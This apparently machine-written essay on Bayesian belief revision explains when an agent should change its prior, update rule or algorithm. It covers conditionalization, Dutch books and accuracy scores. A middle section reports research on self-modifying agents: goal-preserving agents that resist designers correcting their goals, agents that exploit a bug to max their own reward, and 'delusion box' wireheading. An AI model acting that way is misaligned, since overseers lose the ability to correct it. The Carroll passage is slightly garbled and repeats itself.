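# When an AI agent should revise its inference procedure rather than its beliefs

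## What is the difference between revising a belief and revising an inference procedure?

An agent that learns from evidence has beliefs and an inference procedure, which is whatever takes it from evidence and computation to those beliefs. Most learning changes the beliefs and leaves the procedure alone. A forecaster who sees dark clouds becomes more confident of rain but keeps reasoning about clouds in the same way. If the forecaster's method is faulty, looking at more clouds will not fix it. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all asked when an agent should replace its procedure. The question is practical for AI, since some AI systems can edit the code they reason with.

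*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) gives a simple example. An agent is certain that a coin is fair and that its flips are independent, then sees it land heads 100 times in a row. If the agent follows the standard rule for learning from evidence, it must still give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next flip. No run of heads, however long, can change this, because in the agent's model earlier flips carry no information about later ones.

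The obvious repair is to make the agent unsure of the coin's bias, with its confidence spread over every value from 0 to 1. If it starts by treating all biases as equally likely, then after 100 heads it gives another head a probability of 101/102, about 99 per cent. Now suppose a different coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for 100 flips. After these 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent puts the chance of heads on the next flip at exactly one half, whereas a person watching would have noticed the pattern and expected heads. The longer the alternation lasts, the more firmly the agent settles on independent 50-50 flips. Its hypotheses differ only in how often heads comes up, so it uses the number of heads and ignores their order.

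Neither agent can reach the right answer by updating, because updating only redistributes confidence among the hypotheses an agent already has, so each needs a different procedure. Weinstein considers the reply that a better prepared agent would have included alternation from the start. But that agent would also have had to include every other pattern that might ever persuade it, which Weinstein compares to making a chess player fix an entire strategy before the first move. In everyday speech, someone who "believes" that a coin's flips are independent does not mean to go on believing it after a long alternating run, whereas an agent that believes it in the formal sense is committed to doing so.

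### Credences and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayesians, who model rational belief in this way, hold that an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability and that they should change by a rule called conditionalization. On learning evidence E, and nothing more, the agent's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E:

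new cr(H) = old cr(H | E) = old cr(H and E) / old cr(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The following example adds a story to numbers from the same encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments*. An agent has a credence of 1/5 that the road is icy, 1/5 that the bus will be late, and 1/10 that both are true. It then looks outside and sees ice.

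| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after seeing ice |
|---|---|---|
| Icy, bus late | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Icy, bus on time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Not icy, bus late | 0.1 | 0 |
| Not icy, bus on time | 0.7 | 0 |

The credence that the bus will be late has risen from 1/5 to 1/2. The two icy possibilities were equally likely before and still are, since learning only that it is icy gives no reason to favour one over the other.

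The same arithmetic explains the coin examples. The agent that is certain the coin is fair still gives the next toss a one-half probability of heads after 100 heads in a row, because the probability of 101 heads divided by the probability of 100 heads is one half, as it would be after any other sequence. The agent that is unsure of the bias gives zero credence to the hypothesis that the coin alternates by rule, and multiplying zero by a common factor leaves it at zero.

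### Two senses of "prior"

In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, the philosopher Ye distinguishes two meanings of "prior", the Bayesian term for the starting point of an update. In one sense, a prior is the credence an agent held just before it received a given piece of evidence, such as the 1/5 it assigned to a late bus before looking outside. It makes no sense to speak of changing this kind of prior, because it is a fact about the past. In the other sense, a prior is a hypothetical credence function that represents the agent's epistemic standards: how plausible it finds each hypothesis before any evidence, and how strongly it takes each possible piece of evidence to bear on each hypothesis. An agent's standards can change, so this kind of prior can too.

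Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, uses the name "ur-prior" for a function of the second kind. An agent with ur-prior up and total evidence E should have the credences

cr(H) = up(H | E)

Some philosophers take the ur-prior to be the credences the agent started life with, which would make it a fact about the past that the agent can't change. For revising a procedure, the relevant reading is that the ur-prior represents the agent's evidential standards. These depend on the agent's state of mind at a given time, so, as Meacham notes, they can change over time.

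As long as the ur-prior stays fixed and the agent forgets nothing, the two formulas agree, because conditioning on one piece of evidence and then on a second gives the same result as conditioning on both at once. They can disagree when the ur-prior changes. Suppose that after 100 alternating flips, the second coin-watcher adopts a new ur-prior that gives a chance of one in a million to the hypothesis that the coin strictly alternates, starting with heads, and keeps the old hypotheses in their old proportions. The agent then conditions the new ur-prior on the same 100 flips. Its old hypotheses taken together gave that exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 10^31, whereas alternation gives it a probability of 1. The odds are then about 10^25 to 1 in favour of alternation. The agent changed its verdict without new evidence, by judging the same flips by a different standard. This step is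 open to dispute because the agent chose that standard after seeing the flips.

### The parts that an agent can replace

The ur-prior is one component of an inference procedure. An agent could also replace its set of hypotheses, its update rule, the axioms it reasons from, or the algorithm that does the calculation.

Meacham gives a case in which only the prior changes. Two theories fit the available evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other unifies more phenomena. A scientist who has always valued simplicity comes to think that unification matters more, and moves some credence from the simpler theory to the other. Conditionalization does not allow this shift, since the scientist has learned nothing new about the phenomena, yet Meacham thinks one could reasonably regard the change as rational.

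The hypothesis set changes when someone thinks of a new theory. In another of Meacham's examples, a person has a credence of 0.4 in theory T and 0.6 in theory U, then hears of a rival, V, that would also explain the facts. These credences already sum to 1, so if the person only conditionalizes, V can never get any credence, however attractive it is. Giving V some credence means taking it from T and U, so expanding the hypothesis set also changes the prior.

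As an example of revising the update rule, suppose a person sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets how it landed. Seeing the coin raised their credence in heads from 0.5 to 1. Conditionalization makes certainties permanent, so the credence has to stay at 1 even after the memory is gone. Someone who finds this absurd can switch to a rule that conditions the ur-prior on the evidence the person has now, which returns the credence to 0.5. The switch changes how the person gets from evidence to credence but leaves their view of coins the same.

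Axioms matter most to an agent that reasons by proof. Logicians disagree about which inferences are correct. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation is true (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025, *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*). A mathematician who became an intuitionist would lose some old theorems without having found a step in their proofs that was wrong by the old logic. For example, the mathematician could no longer prove that an object exists merely by refuting the claim that it does not.

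An agent needs an algorithm when the ideal calculation is too hard to carry out. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every computable theory and more weight to simpler ones. Weinstein points out that nobody can compute with this kind of prior, so a real agent has to use a substitute. It might consider only programs below a certain length and stop each one after a fixed number of steps. If it later raises those limits, it replaces its algorithm but keeps the ideal that the algorithm approximates. The uncomputability also weakens the objection that, with a large enough prior, every replacement in the five examples would be just another belief update.

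A new prior usually changes some of an agent's credences immediately, but a new update rule may change none of them until the agent next receives evidence or forgets something.

### Why a rule is not one more belief

It might seem that an agent's rules are simply further beliefs, such as the belief that one ought to conditionalize, and that revising a rule is therefore a case of revising a belief. A short dialogue from 1895 shows what is wrong with this. The Tortoise, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has it, accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

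- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and it challenges Achilles to force it to by logic. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. It would first need to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It grants D as well, but then it needs a further premise of the same kind, E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have recorded a thousand and one steps,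 and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The Tortoise accepts as true every rule that Achilles puts to it but fails to infer by any of them. Adding a rule to the premises does not help, because getting from the longer list to the conclusion also takes an inference. W. V. Quine similarly argued that deriving any particular truth from a general logical convention already requires a logical inference (quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021). So an agent could be completely certain that it ought to conditionalize and never do it, or conditionalize perfectly without any opinion about whether it should.

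Fairbank and Hlobil retell a variant by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the person who fails to infer is friendly and cooperative. This person believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but does not see that a universal statement implies its instances. A teacher states that principle, and the person sincerely accepts it but still cannot work out the colour of the raven. To use the principle, the person would have to apply it to the statement about ravens, and moving from "all universal statements imply their instances" to "this universal statement implies its instances" is the kind of inference the person cannot make.

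The line between rule and belief is less sharp than these stories suggest. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, compare an old mechanical calculator with a modern computer. The calculator adds by following rules that its gears embody, but those rules are not written down anywhere in the machine. The computer stores its program in memory as data, which a programmer can change about as easily as any other stored item. Yet the program can run the computer only because the hardware embodies other rules that are not in memory. Devitt and Roberts add that any rule that governs one machine by being written down in it could govern another by being built in. Whether a rule counts as a belief or as part of the procedure therefore depends on how the agent was built, not on the rule's content. An agent that stores its prior as a table of numbers can edit the table much as it edits its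 credences, but it cannot store everything in tables, because it needs a built-in procedure to read them.

People can also start with a belief about a rule and, over time, come to follow the rule itself. A high jumper can start from written instructions for the Fosbury flop, a backward jump, and practise until the movements are automatic. Devitt and Roberts argue that a reasoner can learn a new way of inferring through the same kind of training. Kripke's allies would answer that the change came from the training and not from the belief alone. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the regress does not arise for every rule of inference. Even if an agent cannot adopt the most basic rules just by accepting a belief about them, it may be able to adopt many others that way.

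### How to compare one procedure with another

The most general way for an agent to decide whether to change its procedure is to compare the expected utility of its options. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be. For each option, it then multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Ye illustrates this with a choice of lunch. A chicken salad is sure to give a pleasure of 1, while a duck-egg soup will give either 5 or −5, which the diner thinks are equally likely. The soup's expected utility is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0, so a diner who cares only about this one meal should order the salad. An agent can compare ways of reasoning with the same calculation once it has decided what it wants from them.

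Many philosophers hold that an agent should want its credences to be accurate, that is, close to the truth. The best known measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier 1950) proposed for weather forecasts. To find the score of a set of credences, one takes each possibility, subtracts 1 from the credence if the possibility is the true one and 0 if it is not, squares the difference, and adds up the squares. Ye puts a minus sign in front so that a higher score is better and a perfect score is 0. Suppose there are two possibilities and an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each. Its score is −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2 whichever is true. Credences of 1/3 and 2/3 would score −8/9 if the first possibility is true and −2/9 if the second is, so the agent expects them to score −5/9, which is worse than its own −1/2. But an agent that already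 has credences of 1/3 and 2/3 expects them to score −4/9, which is better than the −1/2 it would get from an even split. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that an agent whose credences form a probability function always expects them to score better than any others. An agent that judges by a strictly proper measure, and considers only the accuracy of its present credences, therefore never expects to gain by swapping them for another fixed set.

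A Dutch book tests whether an agent's credences are coherent, not whether they are accurate. It is a set of bets that the agent accepts individually but that together guarantee it a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplest example, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. It will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false, so it spends $105 to collect $100. A Dutch book can also work across time, against an agent whose credences are coherent at each moment. In the icy road example, the agent might plan to raise its credence in a late bus to 6/10 on seeing ice, when conditionalization would take it to 1/2. A bookmaker who knows of the plan offers three bets, each at a price the agent considers fair when it makes the bet. The agent buys, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if the road is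 icy. It sells, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the bus is late and is called off if there is no ice. If it sees ice, it then buys, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the bus is late.

| Outcome | Bet on ice | Bet sold in advance | Bet bought after seeing ice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ice | −$0.02 | off | never made | −$0.02 |
| Ice, bus late | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| Ice, bus on time | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

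The agent loses 2 cents whatever happens, because it sold a bet at one price while planning to buy it back at a higher one. The theorems behind such arguments depend on assumptions about what the agent might learn. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem for conditionalization requires the possible pieces of evidence to exclude one another, as ice and no ice do.

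Weinstein proves a result of this kind for an agent that watches a sequence unfold and never gives zero probability to any continuation. Such an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when it always conditionalizes. The result applies to the agent that was certain the coin was fair, since a fair coin can produce any sequence. If that agent sees 100 heads and begins to bet on heads, someone could have built a Dutch book against it, although Weinstein also shows that the guaranteed loss is small in proportion to the stakes when the agent had thought such a departure from conditionalizing unlikely. If it keeps its model, no one can build a Dutch book against it, but it will keep selling even-money bets on heads and losing them, because the coin has two heads.

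## How does changing one's reasoning differ from changing one's goals?

The agent that keeps losing money by betting against a two-headed coin could adopt a better model of the coin, or it could stop caring about money. If it cares about money now, it has a reason to make the first change but not the second, which would leave it just as poor. Most of the literature on agents that rewrite themselves is about changes to their goals.

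### Why agents tend to keep their goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and to represent their goals as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, explains why such a system would also protect its utility function. The argument assumes only that the system acts to achieve some goal, can alter its own software, and can roughly predict the effects of doing so. Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist suggests that it take up burning them. If it agrees, its future self will destroy books for as long as it runs. The agent makes this decision while it still loves books, so it refuses.

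Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored. An agent might, oddly, want its stored utility function to read zero. To save memory, it might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. Or it might make itself want revenge even to its own detriment, and let others know so that they leave it alone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a criminal system might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. Each change serves the agent's present goals, so the exceptions are consistent with the argument.

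Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument as theorems. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the policy it will follow at the next step, where a policy is a complete rule from past experience to action. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent can make any such change at any time, but its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions stay fixed.

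Whether an agent would change its own goals depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then, so it uses the bug and gets the highest possible utility without winning a game. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts how the change would affect its behaviour. It leaves the bug alone because a future self whose utility was always 1 would have no reason to play good moves.

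The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that its current policy is the best one by its original utility function, and that it considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring in the model, so the successor has a lower expected utility than the current policy, and the agent rejects it. Any policy it chooses must therefore be as good as the original in every situation it actually reaches, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by it. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. In the vocabulary of *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the realistic agent's goals "tile", meaning that an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. This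 is a problem if the goals are wrong, since the agent will also resist designers who try to correct them.

An agent can keep its goals and still give up its ability to reason. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment. The environment can read an agent's code but not alter it. The paper examines how agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge would respond to an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent would get more reward than it could in any other way, in exchange for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can't correct its mistake.

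### Why better reasoning is different

Omohundro treats the two kinds of change differently. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will perform better from then on, so it has a strong reason to make such changes whether its goal is to play chess or collect stamps.

For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.2 that it will rain and 0.8 that it will stay dry, and have to decide whether to take an umbrella.

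| Choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2, and an agent gets a utility of 10 from having an umbrella in the rain, 3 from going without one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and leaving it has 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the agent leaves it. If the agent adopted a way of reading the sky that always predicted the weather correctly, it would take the umbrella only on rainy days, and its expected utility would rise to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. A second agent with the opposite tastes gets 10 from walking uncovered in the rain, 3 from carrying an umbrella as a sunshade, and 0 otherwise. The same method would also raise its expected utility from 2.4 to 4.4. Both agents would therefore adopt the method, though neither would agree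 to swap goals with the other.

The goal-preservation argument does apply to one kind of change in reasoning. If the first agent raised its credence in rain to 0.4 every day, it would always take the umbrella, which by its present credences is worth 2 instead of 2.4. It rejects that change for the same reason it rejects new goals. Reading the sky is different because the resulting credence is high on days when it will rain and low on days when it won't. The agent can expect this to help without knowing what credence the method will produce tomorrow. Dorst's *Evidence* traces the idea that evidence makes beliefs more accurate and decisions wiser to I. J. Good (1967), and examines puzzles in which the idea fails.

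The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues has no use for better reasoning, because it starts with the best policy its beliefs allow. A real agent can't compute that policy, so it may gain from a better algorithm. But if it judges changes by its present beliefs, it may choose one that makes it learn less. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent built to explore, which means trying actions that look inferior in case it is wrong about them. Exploring usually lowers the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent may remove the part of itself that explores. It could then be stuck with a false model of the world, even though its goals haven't changed.

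### How a changed prior can look like changed goals

The distinction is harder to draw for an observer who sees only what an agent does, because different probabilities and utilities can multiply to the same product. Suppose an agent starts taking an umbrella after raising its credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.4. It would make the same choice if it kept its old credences but came to care twice as much about what happens in the rain and three quarters as much about what happens when it is dry.

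| Agent | Credence in rain | Expected utility of taking umbrella | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Changed prior | 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Changed goals | 0.2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8 |

The factors 2 and 0.75 are the new credences divided by the old ones (0.4/0.2 for rain and 0.6/0.8 for dry). The same method works for any number of possibilities and any set of options, as long as the old prior gave each possibility some credence. If the old credence was zero, no change in payoffs can reproduce the effect of the new prior, because any utility multiplied by zero is zero. An agent that starts acting on a hypothesis it had ruled out must therefore have changed more than its goals.

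Watching the agents respond to evidence doesn't tell them apart either. If they agree on how likely a given forecast is on rainy and on dry days, they keep making the same choices after hearing it. But they disagree about how likely the forecast was in the first place, and an observer can sometimes use this. The economist Drèze gives the example of a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and may cross safely, meet a storm that does minor damage, or meet one that brings down the mast. The sailor's bets reveal only the products of probability and utility. But the sailor could also take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely relative to minor damage, or wait for a forecast that changes the chance of a storm. Choices that involve both the crew and the forecast can reveal the sailor's probabilities, if the chance of each forecast is known independently and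 the crew doesn't change how much the sailor values each result. Drèze grants that many situations, perhaps most, don't meet all the conditions.

Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* describes a more thorough mixing of the two, building on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Each event becomes an arrow on a graph, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its expected utility on the vertical axis. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle, within limits, changes the probabilities and utilities but not the agent's preferences. In Demski's example, an agent may be in Left World, where the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1, or in Right World, where the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. If all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, the agent should go left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, it still prefers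 left, but going left now lowers the probability of Left World from one half to about a quarter. Other axioms for decision theory, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, exclude such rotations, though Demski considers this cheating.

### Accuracy and usefulness

The agent with the changed prior and the agent with the changed goals behave alike, but one of them may be wrong about the weather. Suppose it rains on 40 of the next 100 days. The agent that changed its prior has a credence of 0.4 in rain, which gets a Brier score of −0.72 on each rainy day and −0.32 on each dry day, an average of −0.48. The agent that changed its goals has a credence of 0.2, which gets −1.28 and −0.08, an average of −0.56. The first agent's credences are therefore more accurate, although both agents took an umbrella every day. The scores depend only on the credences and the weather, not on the agents'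 utilities, so no record of the weather could show that the second agent was mistaken to care twice as much about rainy days.

An agent's choices do not uniquely determine its credences, so an observer who wants to apply this test needs to learn them another way, for instance by reading them from the agent's memory. A commenter on Demski's post prefers the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the laws of probability from conditions on coherent belief before bringing in utility. A rival view is that a prior measures how much an agent cares about each possible world, which would make a change of prior a change of goals. That view is hard to accept for a prior about rain, where the record favours one number over another. It is more plausible for a prior over whole universes, since an agent sees only one.

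An agent may want more from a procedure than accuracy. Its goals help determine which questions deserve its effort, and it may have to give up some accuracy now for more later. But an agent that chooses its procedure by reward alone can come to believe something false because the belief is pleasant. Suppose the first agent also enjoys looking forward to a dry day, and this pleasure is worth 15 times its credence that the day will be dry. If it reads the sky perfectly, it expects 4.4 from its choices about the umbrella and 0.8 × 15 = 12 from anticipation, for a total of 16.4. If it adopts a procedure that makes it certain every morning that the day will be dry, it never takes the umbrella and expects only 2.4 from those choices, but it gets the full 15 from anticipation, for a total of 17.4. It therefore picks the second procedure, which is wrong one day in five, even though it has predicted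 the results correctly and judged them by its present goals, as a realistic agent should.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a similar choice about an agent's senses. Each of their agents has a "delusion box", a filter between the agent and the world that the agent can program. An agent that seeks reward sets the filter to show it the maximum reward at every step, once it is confident enough that the filter exists. If it would otherwise earn half the maximum reward on average, a credence above two thirds is enough. An agent rewarded for predicting its next input correctly also uses the filter, feeding itself a sequence that is easy to predict. It gets nearly every prediction right but learns nothing more about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the filter, because it gains most from observations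 it could not have predicted.

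## Can an agent that trusts its prior have a reason to change it?

An agent that wonders whether to replace its ur-prior has to compare it with the alternatives, and the credences it uses for the comparison come from the ur-prior it already has. Many philosophers think that it should never make the change, because its credences would then shift when it had learned nothing new. Ye sets out the main arguments for this view and then argues that changing a prior is sometimes rational. (In this debate "prior" usually means the ur-prior.)

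### Arguments for a fixed prior

Under the rule Meacham calls "ur-prior conditionalization", an agent's credences should equal its ur-prior conditioned on its evidence. Whether this rule forbids a change of prior depends on what an ur-prior is. On one reading, a single function, conditioned on the agent's evidence at any given time, must yield its credences at that time. An agent whose credences shift while its evidence stays the same breaks this rule, since no single function can yield both sets of credences. If the ur-prior instead represents the agent's current evidential standards, an agent that changes its standards and credences together never breaks the rule. Meacham favours a version of the second reading that also requires the standards to be rational.

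One attraction of the rule is that it lets an agent correct its mistakes. Suppose the agent in the icy road example sees ice and wrongly raises its credence in a late bus to 0.6 instead of 0.5. It then hears a traffic report that is twice as likely if the bus is late as if it is on time. If it conditionalizes on its latest credences, it ends up at 3/4 and keeps the effect of the error. If it goes back to its ur-prior and conditions on the ice and the report together, it gets the correct answer, 2/3. This method requires a fairly stable ur-prior, and it can't repair a fault in the ur-prior itself.

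Another argument for fixed priors appeals to conservatism, the principle that an agent should keep its beliefs unless it has a specific reason to doubt them. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends a version on which an agent should not revise a belief in response to information it had rationally considered irrelevant. In one of Schwarz's examples, a machine will produce a perfect copy of a kitchen and the person sitting in it. The original and the copy will then have the same experiences and apparent memories, but only the original ever went to school. On common assumptions about evidence, the original's evidence will then be neutral about which of the two they are. An original whose beliefs follow this evidence will pay 90 cents on Monday for a bet that pays $1 if they once went to school, and sell it back for 60 cents on Saturday, when the copy is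 finished. They are certain to lose 30 cents, although they knew all along that there would be a copy.

Schwarz concludes that the original should stay confident of having gone to school, even though their present evidence doesn't support it. This conflicts with ur-prior conditionalization, which uses only the evidence an agent has now. Conservatism therefore protects an agent's beliefs, even if the agent must sometimes depart from its evidential standards to keep them. Schwarz allows that conservatism may have exceptions, such as agents that have reason to doubt their own rationality, that acquire new concepts, or that can improve their beliefs without new relevant evidence. Most reasons an agent might have for replacing its prior would fall under one of these exceptions.

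Titelbaum offers a different reason for stability. Ye summarises it as the claim that an agent needs stable priors to carry out long-term plans, and replies that this is a practical reason and that many beliefs have no plans depending on them. But Titelbaum's own account is mainly about reasoning. Reasoning takes time, and if an agent stops believing its premises partway through, its conclusion won't rest on what it believes. Someone who spends a week working out the consequences of a theory, but stops believing it on Wednesday without noticing, wastes the rest of the week. Titelbaum is much less worried about deliberate changes of mind than about opinions that change unnoticed. His argument therefore allows an agent to change its priors, as long as it does so rarely and knowingly.

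Brian Hedden, whose argument Ye also reports, starts from the uniqueness thesis, the claim that any body of evidence supports only one set of credences. If an agent with the right prior changed it, the agent would move to credences that its evidence doesn't support. But by the same thesis, an agent with any other prior ought to change it, so Hedden's argument can reassure an agent only if the agent already knows that its prior is right.

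### The accuracy argument

Ye regards the argument from accuracy as the hardest to resist. It relies on measures of accuracy being strictly proper. For the Brier score and two possible worlds, one can prove this property in a few lines. Suppose the agent has a credence of p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, and considers replacing these with q and 1 − q. If the first world is the actual one, the new credences score

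−[(q − 1)² + (1 − q)²] = −2(1 − q)²

If the second world is actual, they score −2q². The agent weights the two results by its present credences, so the score it expects from the new credences is

−2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the agent expects the best score if it changes nothing. It expects any change to lower its score by twice the square of the distance moved. For example, a move from 1/2 to 1/3 lowers the expected score by 2 × (1/6)² = 1/18, from −1/2 to −5/9.

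The proof compares the agent's credences with other fixed numbers, so it doesn't cover a procedure whose output the agent hasn't seen yet. It also concerns a single moment, whereas an ur-prior determines what an agent will believe on any evidence it might receive. So a defender of fixed priors also needs to show that the agent should expect the best results from conditioning its ur-prior on whatever evidence it receives.

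Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that this further step conflicts with evidence externalism, the view that an agent's evidence can include substantial facts about the outside world. Suppose someone sees a cup on a table. An externalist can say that this person's evidence includes the fact that there is a cup, not just that there seems to be one. If they had been looking at a perfect hologram, they would have had only the weaker evidence, but they couldn't have told the difference. On this view, people don't always know what their evidence is, so they can't always follow a rule that tells them to condition on exactly that evidence. Das finds that any accuracy argument for ur-prior conditionalization has to assume that it is rational, before any experience, to be certain that one's evidence will always be true and that one will always be able to tell by introspection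 what it is. Externalists reject this assumption, and Das doubts that the argument can succeed even for those who reject externalism.

*Updating for Externalists* argues that externalists should replace conditionalization with another rule, which matches conditionalization whenever an agent's evidence will show what its total evidence is. If the paper is right, an agent with fallible senses could have an accuracy-based reason to change its update rule while keeping its prior.

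### Methods that recommend themselves

Even where the accuracy argument works, it shows only that the agent's prior looks best by the agent's own standards. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how much that is worth. An inductive method, for Lewis, is a systematic way of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. One can use a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if it "recommends itself", meaning that no rival is more accurate by the method's own estimates.

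An agent has good reason not to trust a method that fails this test. Lewis compares such a method to a consumer magazine that ranks consumer magazines and puts a competitor first. A reader who trusted the magazine would switch to the competitor. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust, but it isn't sufficient. Lewis gives the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into the crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes".

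Lewis hoped that immodest methods would be rare enough for the test to be useful, and tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds an imaginary sample, containing equal numbers of each kind of thing, to the real one and takes the frequencies in the combined sample as its estimates. The size of the imaginary sample, written λ, determines how cautiously the method learns. For a coin, λ = 2 means adding one head and one tail. After 100 heads in a row, this gives another head a probability of (100 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 101/102, the same as for the agent that began by treating all biases as equally likely.

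Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, based on squared errors in estimating frequencies, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, so it seemed that an agent could find the right method by checking which one recommends itself. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. This method has no imaginary sample, so after a single head it assigns probability 1 to heads on another flip. Lewis thought no reasonable person would accept this and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis reported Stephen Spielman's proposed repair, which ignores how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has excluded. Spielman proved that with this change every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so the test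 cannot be used to choose among them.

A strictly proper measure such as the Brier score has the same effect on a much larger scale, because any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to score better than any others. This is true even of an agent that expects the opposite of past patterns. Suppose such an agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that a coin will land heads, and after each flip uses Carnap's formula for λ = 2 with heads and tails swapped. After 100 heads in a row, its credence in another head is 1/102. It expects this credence to get a Brier score of about −0.02 and an ordinary learner's credence of 101/102 to get about −1.94, so by its own estimate, becoming an ordinary learner would be a serious mistake.

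The agent's bad record doesn't give it a reason to change its prior, because the agent interprets the record using that same prior. It began almost certain that it wouldn't see a run of 100 heads, which it gave a probability of about 1 in 10^160. After seeing one, it still thinks that tails are overdue. Ye mentions an objection from formal learning theory, which judges methods by whether they reach the truth in the long run. The objection is that an agent that reasons this way can't converge to the truth, but this applies a standard other than expected accuracy by the agent's own prior.

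Ye explains that the main argument for using strictly proper measures is that every probability function might be the rational one for someone, given some evidence, so a measure shouldn't make any of them undermine itself. Philosophers therefore choose the measure partly so that every probability function will recommend itself. An agent learns nothing about whether its prior is any good from the fact that the prior recommends itself under such a measure.

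### Losing accuracy now to gain it later

Ye accepts that accuracy is the main goal in deciding what to believe, that accuracy measures should be strictly proper, and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Ye argues that an agent may care about the accuracy of its future credences as well as its present ones.

In the lunch example, a diner who cares only about one meal should order the salad, worth 1, rather than the soup, worth 5 or −5 with equal probability. Suppose instead that the diner will choose between the same two dishes again next week. Ordering salad both times gives a total of 2. If they order the soup this week, they can have it again if they like it and switch to salad if they don't, for an expected total of 0.5 × (5 + 5) + 0.5 × (−5 + 1) = 3. The soup is now the better first choice because the diner learns whether they like it before ordering again.

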